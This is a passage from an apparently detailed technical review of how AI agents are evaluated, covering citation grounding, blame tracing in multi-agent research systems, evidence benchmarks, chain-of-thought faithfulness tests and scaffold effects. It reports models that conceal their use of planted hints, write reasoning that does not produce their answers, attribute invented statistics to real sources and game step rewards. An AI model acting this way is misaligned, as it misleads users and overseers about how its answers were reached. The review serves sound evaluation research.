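- Roughly 15% to 20% or more had no support in any of these pages.

If every claim needs its own citation, recall was below 50%. Only about 1% to 2% of the cited links were made up, so missing and misplaced citations were a much bigger problem than fake ones.

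Unsupported claims were also less accurate. On a five-point scale, claims in the ChatGPT conversations averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited search result did, and 2.84 when nothing did. The gap was smaller on DeepSeek, where claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 4.17 and unsupported claims averaged 3.92. The scores came from a model with web search, and this may exaggerate the difference, because when a claim appears on few web pages, the assistant is less likely to have retrieved support for it and the scorer is less likely to confirm it.

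Amani and colleagues report that their entailment judges agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, but this is weak evidence. The test had 30 items, and the three annotators agreed with one another on only 78% of comparisons, with a κ of 0.17, which implies that they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. If the labels were a simple yes or no, about 85% of them must have been the same, so a judge that always gave that answer would have matched the annotators almost as often as the entailment judges did.

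### Tracing a mistake to one agent in a team

Deep research systems, which write long reports with citations, usually divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A citation can go missing at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, find where this happens by testing each agent's output against what that agent received, on the assumption that its input was correct. For each sentence, a judge model works through three tests:

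1. It copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't entail the sentence, the agent has hallucinated.
2. It removes the passages that came without a citation and tests entailment again. If the sentence now fails, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. The sentence fails if it has none, or if the passages that match its citations are not enough to entail it.

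The bridge task could produce all four errors.

| Error | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Writes that Lorne trained in Vienna, which no note mentions |
| Reliance on uncited input | Repeats a note that gives 1889 without a source |
| Uncited output | Takes 1889 from a note that cites the museum page, but drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | States the age, which depends on two pages, and cites only the archive |

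The method explains a faulty sentence in the final report by first testing the agent that wrote the report. If that agent made no mistake, the method tests the agent that supplied the supporting passages, and so on back to the web pages. Hirsch and colleagues applied it to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
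|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The systems need different fixes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages, which better software could probably prevent. TrajectoryKit runs all its agents on a small open model, and its orchestrator often attributed invented statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the type of error depends more on the model's strength than on the division of labour, but they did not test this by swapping models.

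AI-Q's orchestrator looks much worse in the table than in separate tests of each agent. In a random sample, 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences contained a mistake, compared with 70.8% of the researchers' sentences. One reason for the difference is that many of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backward and stops at the first faulty agent, so if a researcher invents a date and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The method also matched human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences, so it is better suited to finding patterns than to settling individual cases.

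Hirsch and colleagues used the results to try two fixes on AI-Q. The first gave the orchestrator short extracts from web pages instead of the researchers' notes, because only 3.8% of the extracts were faulty. The second added an instruction not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to just under 70% with each fix. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so its gain may be due to chance. Comparing the systems question by question would test this more precisely.

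### Evidence the agent saw

A citation can pass all these tests even if the agent never read the page. Suppose the bridge agent produces 1889 from memory and cites the museum biography because the link appeared in its search results. The page gives 1889, so citation recall and precision are both perfect. An evaluator needs the trajectory to see that the agent never opened the page.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate live websites by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Each of its 220 tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, comes with a list of facts that the agent must see before it can justify an answer. In one task, a user wants IKEA furniture for a tiny flat where a cousin sometimes stays overnight. The agent may recommend any suitable item, but it must have seen that the item can serve as a bed without dominating the room.

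Each run receives three marks, which are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- s: the answer appears to complete the task.
- e: all the required evidence appeared on screen during the run.
- g: the evidence on screen supports the answer's core claims.

The benchmark reports three averages over all tasks:

- Task success rate: the average of s
- Evidence success rate: the average of s × e
- Grounded success rate: the average of s × e × g

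Each condition adds to the previous one, so the rates can only stay level or fall. In one run, a user with a background in finance asked for a beginner's certificate in data analytics on Coursera. The agent waited twice on the home page, opened nothing, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The recommendation was sensible, so the run counts towards task success. But it fails on evidence, because the home page showed the certificate's name and provider but not whether it suits beginners.

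The table combines the English and Korean results for the three commercial agents, in percent.

| Model behind the agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.2 | 70.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 35.0 |

The choice of rate affects the ranking. Claude is 15 points ahead of GPT on task success but slightly behind it on grounded success.

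Gemini appeared to succeed on 183 tasks, and 107 of those successes were grounded. In 28 of the remaining 76 (12.7% of all tasks), the agent had not seen some of the required evidence. More often, in the other 48 (21.8% of all tasks), it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. In one such run, the agent looked at photographs of a recreation area and reported that they showed a child playing in the sand, which the human annotator did not accept. Gemini's grounded success rate was 64% on tasks where it had to match the user's words to a site's labels, 42% where it had to infer unstated needs, and 39% where it had to use images or icons. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also identifies evidence grounding as a main bottleneck for agents that search personal files.

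A judge model assigns the marks from the recorded screenshots. It first transcribes the text and describes the images, then matches the required facts and the agent's claims to this transcript and decides whether the transcript supports them. The judge agreed with human annotators on 91.3% of 126 runs, with a κ of 0.86. Agreement was higher with the transcript (between 89% and 97%, depending on the length of the run) than when the judge worked directly from the screenshots (between 58% and 72%).

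Nam and colleagues also had three people review 27 Gemini runs that the judge had failed for missing evidence. All three agreed with the judge on 25. They did no such review of the 48 runs with excessive claims, even though the judge and the human annotators disagreed more often about whether claims were supported than about whether evidence was missing. The 12.7% figure for missing evidence is therefore better established than the 21.8% figure for excessive claims.

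Telling Gemini not to rely on internal knowledge raised the share of its apparent successes that were grounded from 58% to 69%, but the agent completed far fewer tasks, and its grounded success rate fell from 48.6% to 43.6%. Agents evidently need to become more willing to look for evidence and better at finding it.

### Replacing the judge with rules

Some evidence requirements are hard to judge from a log alone. A judge model may not know which folders an agent should have searched, or which documents a particular employee was allowed to read. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, replaces the judge with rules that a program can check. The software drafts them from an observed run, and a person corrects them. There are three types of question:

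- Silence: did something fail to happen? The agent must search a listed set of places before answering no.
- Perspective: could a certain employee have known something on a certain date? Documents from after that date, or closed to that employee's role, are off limits.
- Counterfactual: would one event have happened without another? The agent must retrieve evidence for both, and the records must share an identifier such as a ticket number.

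The answer and the trace, meaning the log of searches and opened documents, each receive a score between 0 and 1. The combined score is

S = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trace score) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke a rule about access or time. The answer and trace weights are 0.3 and 0.7 for Silence, 0.4 and 0.6 for Perspective, and 0.5 each for Counterfactual. Suppose an agent answers a Perspective question correctly and has a trace score of 0.8, but a quarter of its calls were off limits. Its score is (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8) × 0.75², or about 0.50. The squared term prevents an agent from making up for many violations with accurate answers.

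Flynt tested an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company. One question was whether anyone had created an internal wiki page involving an employee named Jamie on 2 March. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it didn't. The response received an answer score of 0 and a trace score of 0.273, for a combined score of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

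The contrast proves less than it seems to, because the judges received only the question and the response and could not have known that the page existed. The agent's answer was also wrong, so checking it against an ordinary answer key would have revealed the mistake. The case shows judges missing an error, whereas Flynt's main concern is right answers reached from invalid evidence. The other two worked examples don't show a right answer reached that way either, because their answer scores are 0 and 0.062.

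Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the rules. The trace score of 0.273 equals 3/11, and the rules listed eleven items to search, which suggests that the agent opened three of them. Yet Flynt gives the agent's coverage of the search space as zero. In the Perspective example, the agent opened meeting transcripts that were closed to the employee's role and committed seven violations, but its combined score of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, with no penalty.

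The agent's average answer score was lower with access to the company's documents than without it on Silence questions (0.359 against 0.487) and Counterfactual questions (0.063 against 0.220). Either the agent used the documents badly or the wording of some questions gave away the answer. If the wording gave away the answer, the answer score is a poor measure of how well the agent used the evidence.

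Fixed rules still have an advantage over a judge model because they always give the same log the same score. A developer comparing two versions of an agent can therefore be sure that a change in the trace score comes from the agent's behaviour and not from an inconsistent judge.

### Groundedness of each reasoning step

The evidence may support all of an agent's final claims but not the reasoning that led to them. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that checks the reasoning step by step. Each piece of reasoning gets a label G, which is 1 if the evidence retrieved so far supports its factual content and 0 if not. A run's reasoning quality index is its average G, and an agent's index is the average over its runs.

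In the original six-step bridge log, the evidence supports three pieces of reasoning: that the date of birth is still missing, that the encyclopedia describes a different person, and that the two dates are 42 years apart. The other three are plans or expectations, such as starting with the designer's name, and nothing the agent has read supports them. The index is therefore 0.5, although the run contains no mistake.

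Shao and colleagues had experts annotate 190 runs, with an agreement of κ = 0.81. They then used GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with the experts at κ = 0.73, to label 28,493 runs by agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The ordinary model with a few examples in its prompt had the highest index, 0.27, ahead of four versions trained to search with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues conclude that training for correct answers does not teach grounded reasoning. FaithMed's rewards for evidence use address this gap directly.

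The results for different kinds of reasoning complicate that conclusion. When agents summarised what they had found, one trained version scored 0.56 and another 0.63, but every agent scored below 0.2 when planning its next search. Shao and colleagues treat planning as the agents' greatest weakness, but a plan to search for a date of birth needs a good reason more than a source. An agent that writes more plans will tend to have a lower overall index than one whose factual claims are equally well supported, so the scores for summaries are more informative than the index.

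SeekBench also measures whether agents wait for enough evidence before answering. It labels search results as good evidence if they are clear and sufficient to answer the question. The untrained model answered without finding good evidence in 63.1% of runs, compared with 51.1% when it had examples in its prompt and 35.3% for the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Waiting is valuable because the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without it. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the timing of answers, even though the written reasoning scored worse. The 31.6% is still low, which suggests that agents often misread good evidence or that the labels are too generous.

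### Common knowledge, required evidence and unread pages

Strict grounding rules can penalise sensible inferences. EVIDENT's instructions forbid the judge to use common sense as evidence, and a reason for a recommendation fails if the judge can only say that the page "suggests" or "implies" it. This strictness makes sense for prices and availability, which an agent can't know without looking. But a literal judge might also reject "42" because neither the archive nor the museum page prints the number. Rashkin and colleagues' ordinary reader would accept it.

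The boundary is hard to draw even for that reader. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives the running times of three films, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, so people will disagree about whether the passage supports the claim.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense. Some of the 48 Gemini runs with excessive claims may therefore contain only harmless inferences. The judge can also be too lenient, as when it accepted the claims about the recreation area's photographs. The grounded success rate would be easier to interpret if it distinguished claims that contradict the evidence, claims that need specialist knowledge and claims that any reader would infer.

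The required evidence also reflects annotators' choices. When Nam and colleagues had two people independently write evidence lists for 50 tasks, the lists were equivalent on 48. This shows that the guidelines are clear enough to follow, but not that every item is necessary, since both people used the same guidelines. In one task, an agent had to check whether any storm warnings were active for Oklahoma City. It used the weather service's search box and correctly answered that there were none. The human annotator and one judge model accepted the run, but two other judges failed it because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page.

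GroundEval's lists can cause a similar problem. An agent has to search widely before it can say that a page doesn't exist, but finding the page is enough to show that it does. If the trace score is the share of listed items the agent opened, as the 3/11 suggests, an agent that went straight to the wiki page and stopped would score 0.09, while the agent that never found the page scored 0.273.

A log shows what an agent fetched, which may differ from what it used. Flynt notes that documents placed in the prompt beforehand do not appear among the recorded tool calls, so the rules cannot detect when an agent uses them as evidence. Evidence can also be lost during scoring. In one EVIDENT run, a product photograph supported the agent's description of a table with a round top and slim legs, but the transcript omitted these details and all three judge models scored the run incorrectly.

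The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose the bridge agent opens the museum biography, ignores it and gives 1889 from memory. The page was on screen and supports the claim, so the run counts as grounded. This hardly matters to a user who only wants to verify the age, because the page supports it either way. But a developer may need to know whether the agent would have followed the page if the page had shown a different year. The log can't show this, but the developer could test it by changing the year on a copy of the page and running the agent again.

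## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Most step scorers grade the reasoning that an agent writes down. The grade measures the agent's actual reasoning only if the written steps helped produce the answer. If the agent had chosen its answer before it started writing, a high grade shows only that it can write a good explanation.

A written step is valid if it follows from the evidence and the steps before it, useful if it makes success more likely, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Label Studio's *Step-level vs. outcome-level evaluation* lists validity and utility among the qualities evaluators can score in a step. Faithfulness is harder to score because the same sentence can be faithful in one run and unfaithful in another.

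| Written step | What happened | Valid | Useful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931 minus 1889 is 42." | The agent got its answer from this subtraction. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "1931 minus 1889 is 42." | The agent recalled the age and added the subtraction afterwards. | Yes | No | No |
| "The bridge opened in 1927." | The agent misread the page and used the wrong year. | No | No | Yes |

An evaluator could score the logged searches and page visits instead of the written reasoning, as some grounding checks do, but a log doesn't show how the agent got from what it read to its answer.

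### Deletions, inserted errors and planted cues

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the answer changes too. Suppose the bridge agent writes three steps: the bridge opened in 1931, Lorne was born in 1889, and the difference is 42.

- **Deletion:** The evaluator removes the birth year and asks for the answer again. If the answer is still 42, the agent didn't need that step.
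- **Truncation:** The evaluator cuts the reasoning off after the first step and makes the agent answer at once.
- **Error insertion:** The evaluator changes 1889 to 1898 and lets the agent continue. An answer of 33 shows that the agent relied on the step.
- **Planted cue:** The evaluator adds "I think it's 45" to the question. If the answer changes to 45 and the reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning omits something that affected the answer.

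The cue test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text that suggested a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted although their reasoning never mentioned the added text. Later reasoning models sometimes wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) cite Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, and Young (2026), who put the faithfulness of 12 open models between 39.7% and 89.9%. Because these results vary so widely, a single cue test is weak evidence about models in general.

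*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An agent might see "45", recheck the dates and describe that check accurately. Its account would be incomplete, but each step it describes could still have contributed to the answer.

The other tests change the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) truncated models' reasoning and inserted mistakes written by another model. They also paraphrased the steps to test whether the exact wording carried hidden information, and found no sign that such information was an important source of the models' accuracy. More recently, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses truncation, inserted mistakes and a test that replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler.

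### The medical questions: decorative or redundant steps?

Basu and Chakraborty ran deletion tests on 16 models. They asked each model to think step by step, and they split its response into sentences. They then deleted one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. In a second test, they showed the model only one of its sentences.

Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 93.4% of 486 medical exam questions correctly. Deleting a sentence of its written reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to reproduce the answer 88.9% of the time. One question describes a man with bladder cancer who develops tinnitus after chemotherapy. Claude wrote two steps that identified the drug as cisplatin and explained how it works. Deleting either one did not change its answer.

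Basu and Chakraborty conclude that such steps are decorative, meaning that the model writes them without using them. The steps may instead be redundant, meaning that the model uses them but can recover what any one sentence contributed. It is hard to tell which, because the prompts kept the question visible throughout. A model that knows cisplatin can damage hearing can work out the answer again from the question, whichever sentence is missing. Getting the same answer without a sentence therefore doesn't show whether that sentence helped the first time.

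The paper's main argument against redundancy is mistaken. If a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can break only one of them, so at most 1/k of deletions should change the answer. GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 0.1% of deletions when judging whether short reviews were positive or negative, so by this inequality it could have at most 1,000 routes. Basu and Chakraborty instead infer that it would need at least 1,000, which is absurd. Two independent routes are enough to make every deletion harmless, because one of them always survives.

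Other experiments support the redundancy explanation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting, paraphrasing or blanking out a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to models recovering the answer from other steps. Basu and Chakraborty's own data fit this explanation. On invented reviews with one clear cue, deletions changed the answers of three models with supposedly decorative reasoning 3% to 18% of the time. The rate rose to 28% to 35% when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", and the steps no longer all supported the same answer.

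Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured redundancy by cutting correct solutions short. They made four reasoning models answer after the first step of a correct solution, then after two steps, and so on. If a solution has N steps and the model first answers correctly after k of them, the solution's redundancy is 1 − k/N. In one case, the first of 86 steps was enough, so the redundancy was 98.8%. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across two sets of mathematical problems, and from 46% to 85% even on the hardest problems.

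The test always kept at least one step, so it can't show whether the first step helped or whether the model could have answered without any steps. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same openings of Qwen3-30B's solutions to the harder problem set, in place of Qwen3 itself, redundancy fell from 91% to 31%. Many openings evidently did not contain enough for another model to answer, and Qwen3 supplied the rest itself. Part of the drop may be because GPT-4o-mini is worse at mathematics.

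Results in Basu and Chakraborty's study suggesting that some models need nearly every step look unreliable. Deleting steps changed o4-mini's verdict on reviews 88.3% of the time, and a single sentence reproduced the verdict only 1.6% of the time. But the model could still see the review and had only two possible answers, so even guessing would have matched the verdict about half the time. Empty or unreadable replies are a more likely explanation than careful reasoning. Errors in extracting answers can also distort these rates. The program that read Claude's news classifications at first mistook passing mentions of a category for Claude's answer. Correcting it lowered the measured rate at which deletions changed the answer from 73% to 3.5%.

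Results for related models also conflict. On grade-school arithmetic, Basu and Chakraborty report that deletions changed the answer 91% to 93% of the time for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Zhai and colleagues found that only 4.4% of steps were critical for a smaller model trained the same way. The models differ in size, but the two teams also divided the reasoning differently and asked for answers in different ways. A deletion rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact procedure.

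Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the written steps matter to the answer. But they also cite Han, Lee and Do (2026), who found in *RFEval* that rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, so the effect of this training is unsettled.

Under either reading of the medical result, a grader that finds a fault in one of Claude's sentences can't assume that the fault put the answer at risk. The readings differ on whether the explanation as a whole affected the answer, and deleting one sentence at a time can't settle that. Deleting together all the sentences that carry the same information would be a better test.

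### Errors matter more on hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, inserted an error into one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it, or carry on as if it weren't there.

The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, followed the error.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Followed the error |
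|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The arithmetic errors were changed numbers or operators, while those in the other two rows were verbal, such as ruling out the correct option. Jia and Mu therefore also inserted numerical errors into a harder arithmetic task, where the model followed 64.5% of them. The model seems to rely more on its written steps when it can't easily find the answer another way.

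The size of the effect is less certain. People who checked a random sample found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% for general knowledge and 0% for arithmetic, so the three kinds of task ranked in the same order under both methods.

If an error in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the result is also ambiguous. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has read its reasoning and corrected it, but a model that ignores the error may not be using the text at all. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with a judge model. The judge labelled between 4% and 89% of the continuations that didn't follow the error as ignoring it, depending on how its instructions were worded.

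Jia and Mu point out that these experiments test whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. An agent might work out 42 internally by subtracting the years and then describe that calculation accurately. Changing the text would not change its answer, even though the original description was true.

### Editing a checklist

Ordinary reasoning is loosely structured, so it is often unclear how editing a step should change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the steps. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against six to eight true-or-false criteria, each worth a set number of points, and adds up the score. If an evaluator changes a two-point criterion from true to false, the score should fall by two.

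Let m be the model's checklist, y its answer, and C(m) the answer that the rule gives for that checklist. The researchers edit the checklist to m* and ask for a new answer, y*. They report two rates:

- Consistency before the edit: the share of cases where y = C(m).
- Consistency before and after: the share where y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*).

Some edits corrected a faulty checklist, while others introduced an error into a correct one. The team tested 12 models on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for the two largest models, in percent.

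| Task | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, before and after | Llama-3.1-70B, before | Llama-3.1-70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 83 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Checking facts | 45 | 10 | 81 | 59 |
| Checking statements against tables | 66 | 56 | 47 | 35 |
| Predicting a program's output | 74 | 16 | 60 | 43 |

On average, consistency fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks, and by less on the table task. The largest reported fall was Qwen3's on programs, probably because the program was still visible, so a capable model could work out the output without following the edited record of its variables.

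Ignoring a false record is sensible if the aim is a correct answer, but it is a problem for someone who corrects a checklist and expects the decision to follow. Somov and colleagues told models to trust the edited version over everything else. For Qwen3-8B, this raised consistency before and after the edit from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer responses that followed the edit raised consistency on grading to 73%, but on fact-checking it was 29%, slightly below the original 31%.

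Having a program apply the rule worked much better. The model passed its checklist to the program, which calculated the answer, and in most cases consistency fell by less than three points. This design makes the answer depend on the checklist, but it doesn't show that the model had good reasons for what it entered there.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A wrong step followed by a right answer is indirect evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that, asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. Either two mistakes cancelled out or the model didn't get the answer from the step it wrote.

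Advani collected 10,734 responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks covered arithmetic, school science and questions that require facts from several documents. Three judge models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani classed the reasoning in a response as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

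The paper calls this reasoning "fundamentally flawed", which overstates what the threshold shows. A response with two partly flawed steps out of four averages 0.75, so it counts as flawed even if its conclusion doesn't depend on those steps. A response with one completely wrong step out of five averages 0.8 and passes. The judges agreed with one another (κ = 0.66), but this doesn't show that people would give the same scores.

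Advani also tested ways to improve the reasoning. The effects below are differences in average score divided by the standard deviation, so 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

- **Retrieval:** Supplying relevant source material improved scores by 0.51 to 0.93 on the multi-document questions and by 0.23 to 0.43 on arithmetic. It had almost no effect on school science.
- **Self-critique:** Asking a model to find and correct errors in its own reasoning lowered scores by 0.14 on average. Telling it to verify each step as it went had a similar effect.

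The retrieval results are a best case, because Advani gave the models the correct material instead of making them search for it. Advani reports that retrieval reduced calculation errors by 7.6%, but that is the drop in their share of all errors, from 60.3% to 52.7%. The share of invented facts rose from 25.2% to 29.7%. These shares don't show whether either kind of error became less common.

Advani suggests that small models asked to review their work produce text that resembles a review and make new mistakes in the process. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and larger models may benefit from self-critique. The result gives evaluators reason not to treat a paragraph of self-checking as evidence that an agent checked its work.

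### Staged disclosure

Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative, because a model can learn to write convincing steps that don't affect its answer, much as agents learn to game other step rewards. Staged disclosure instead makes the answer depend on what the model wrote.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested an early method that splits a question into smaller ones. Errors inserted into the reasoning changed the answer much more often with this method than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

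Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, withhold part of the question. For a multiple-choice question, the process has two stages:

1. The model sees the question without the options and writes a free-form response. The instructions forbid it to repeat the question.
2. The same model or another one sees the response and the options, but not the question, and picks the option that best matches the response.

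For arithmetic problems, the first stage replaces the numbers with variables, so the model has to write a general formula. The second stage supplies the numbers and runs the formula as code.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Standard test | Staged, same model picks | Staged, GPT-4o picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
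| Gemma 2-9B | 30.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 32.3 | 30.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.4 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 47.0 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 58.1 | 51.5 | 47.5 |

The larger models generally did worse without the options, perhaps because they could no longer compare them or rule some out. In one school science question, Phi-4 picked the right option under the standard test. In the staged version, it wrote that the nucleus was not part of the atom, and the second stage picked a wrong option that matched this statement.

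The gap between the best and worst models fell from 37 points to 21 when each model picked its own option, and to 12 when GPT-4o picked. Yan and colleagues argue that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models, partly because small models lose points for badly formatted answers. But GPT-4o may also have used its own knowledge, even though its instructions were only to match the response to an option. If it corrected poor responses and sometimes overruled good ones, that would also narrow the gap.

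When the researchers replaced the first-stage response with an expert's correct explanation, the models picked the right option between 95.5% and 99.3% of the time. When asked to judge whether the explanations were correct, the same models accepted between 65.6% and 97.3% of them. These results support the method by showing that the second stage recognises good reasoning. Giving it deliberately wrong explanations would show whether it also follows bad reasoning to the wrong option, as the method requires.

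For the bridge task, the first stage could ask for notes on the designer and the bridge without revealing that the question is about age. The second stage would calculate the age from the notes alone. If the agent wrote 1889 in the notes from memory, the answer would still be 42, so an evaluator would also have to check the notes against the pages the agent had opened.

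## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold?

Step values, grounded success rates and the other scores described above measure a model and its scaffold together. Suppose the museum page in the bridge task fails to load and the scaffold reloads it automatically. The agent reads 1889 and answers 42, but the model never had to deal with the failure. Without automatic reloading, the same model would have to notice the error and decide what to do.

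### Crossing models with scaffolds

To separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, an evaluator runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs. The average score of each pair is then a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise

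The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all scaffolds and the overall mean. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average score across all models. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model-scaffold pair scores than those two effects predict. One run per pair isn't enough to separate the interaction from noise.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of five models and four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The table covers two of the models and two of the scaffolds, and shows how many tasks out of 63 each pairing solved on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. OpenHands is a configurable open platform, and PI is a lean scaffold that leaves more to the model.

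| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Claude solved 5 more tasks than the other model in OpenHands and 19 fewer in PI. The model effects are ±3.5 tasks around the mean of 31, and the scaffold effects are ±2.5. Adding Claude's and OpenHands' effects to the mean predicts 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks. Claude solved 36, so the interaction is 6 tasks, and it has the same size in every cell. The squares of the three effects (12.25, 6.25 and 36) are proportional to their shares of the variation, which are 22% for the model, 11% for the scaffold and 66% for the interaction. Which scaffold is better here depends on the model.

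Noise could produce some of this. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks with PI than with OpenHands, while GPT solved 7 more. The gap between these two changes, 24 tasks, is about three standard errors if the tasks are a random sample of similar ones. That is fairly strong evidence, although these four scores are the most striking part of a larger table.

Judging from the logs, such differences may arise from how scaffolds handle stuck commands and repeated errors. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. GPT set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This stopped 55 runs, 48 of them by the model Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without its content. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had completed its design but before it had written any code.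 The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

### The GAIA comparison

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions before collecting any data. The study gave five models three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the standard agent loop.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** the model plans in one role, acts in a second and reviews the result in a third, which can send it back for more work.
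- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), leaving out attempts that ended in a technical error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
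| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace's main result is that the scaffold alone changed Opus's accuracy by 28 percentage points. The table gives 29 because the headline figure excludes only one kind of error. If errors count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. Most of the errors came from a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching tool, which affected about a sixth of Opus's attempts with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. If those attempts were on harder questions than average, excluding them makes that scaffold look more accurate than it is.

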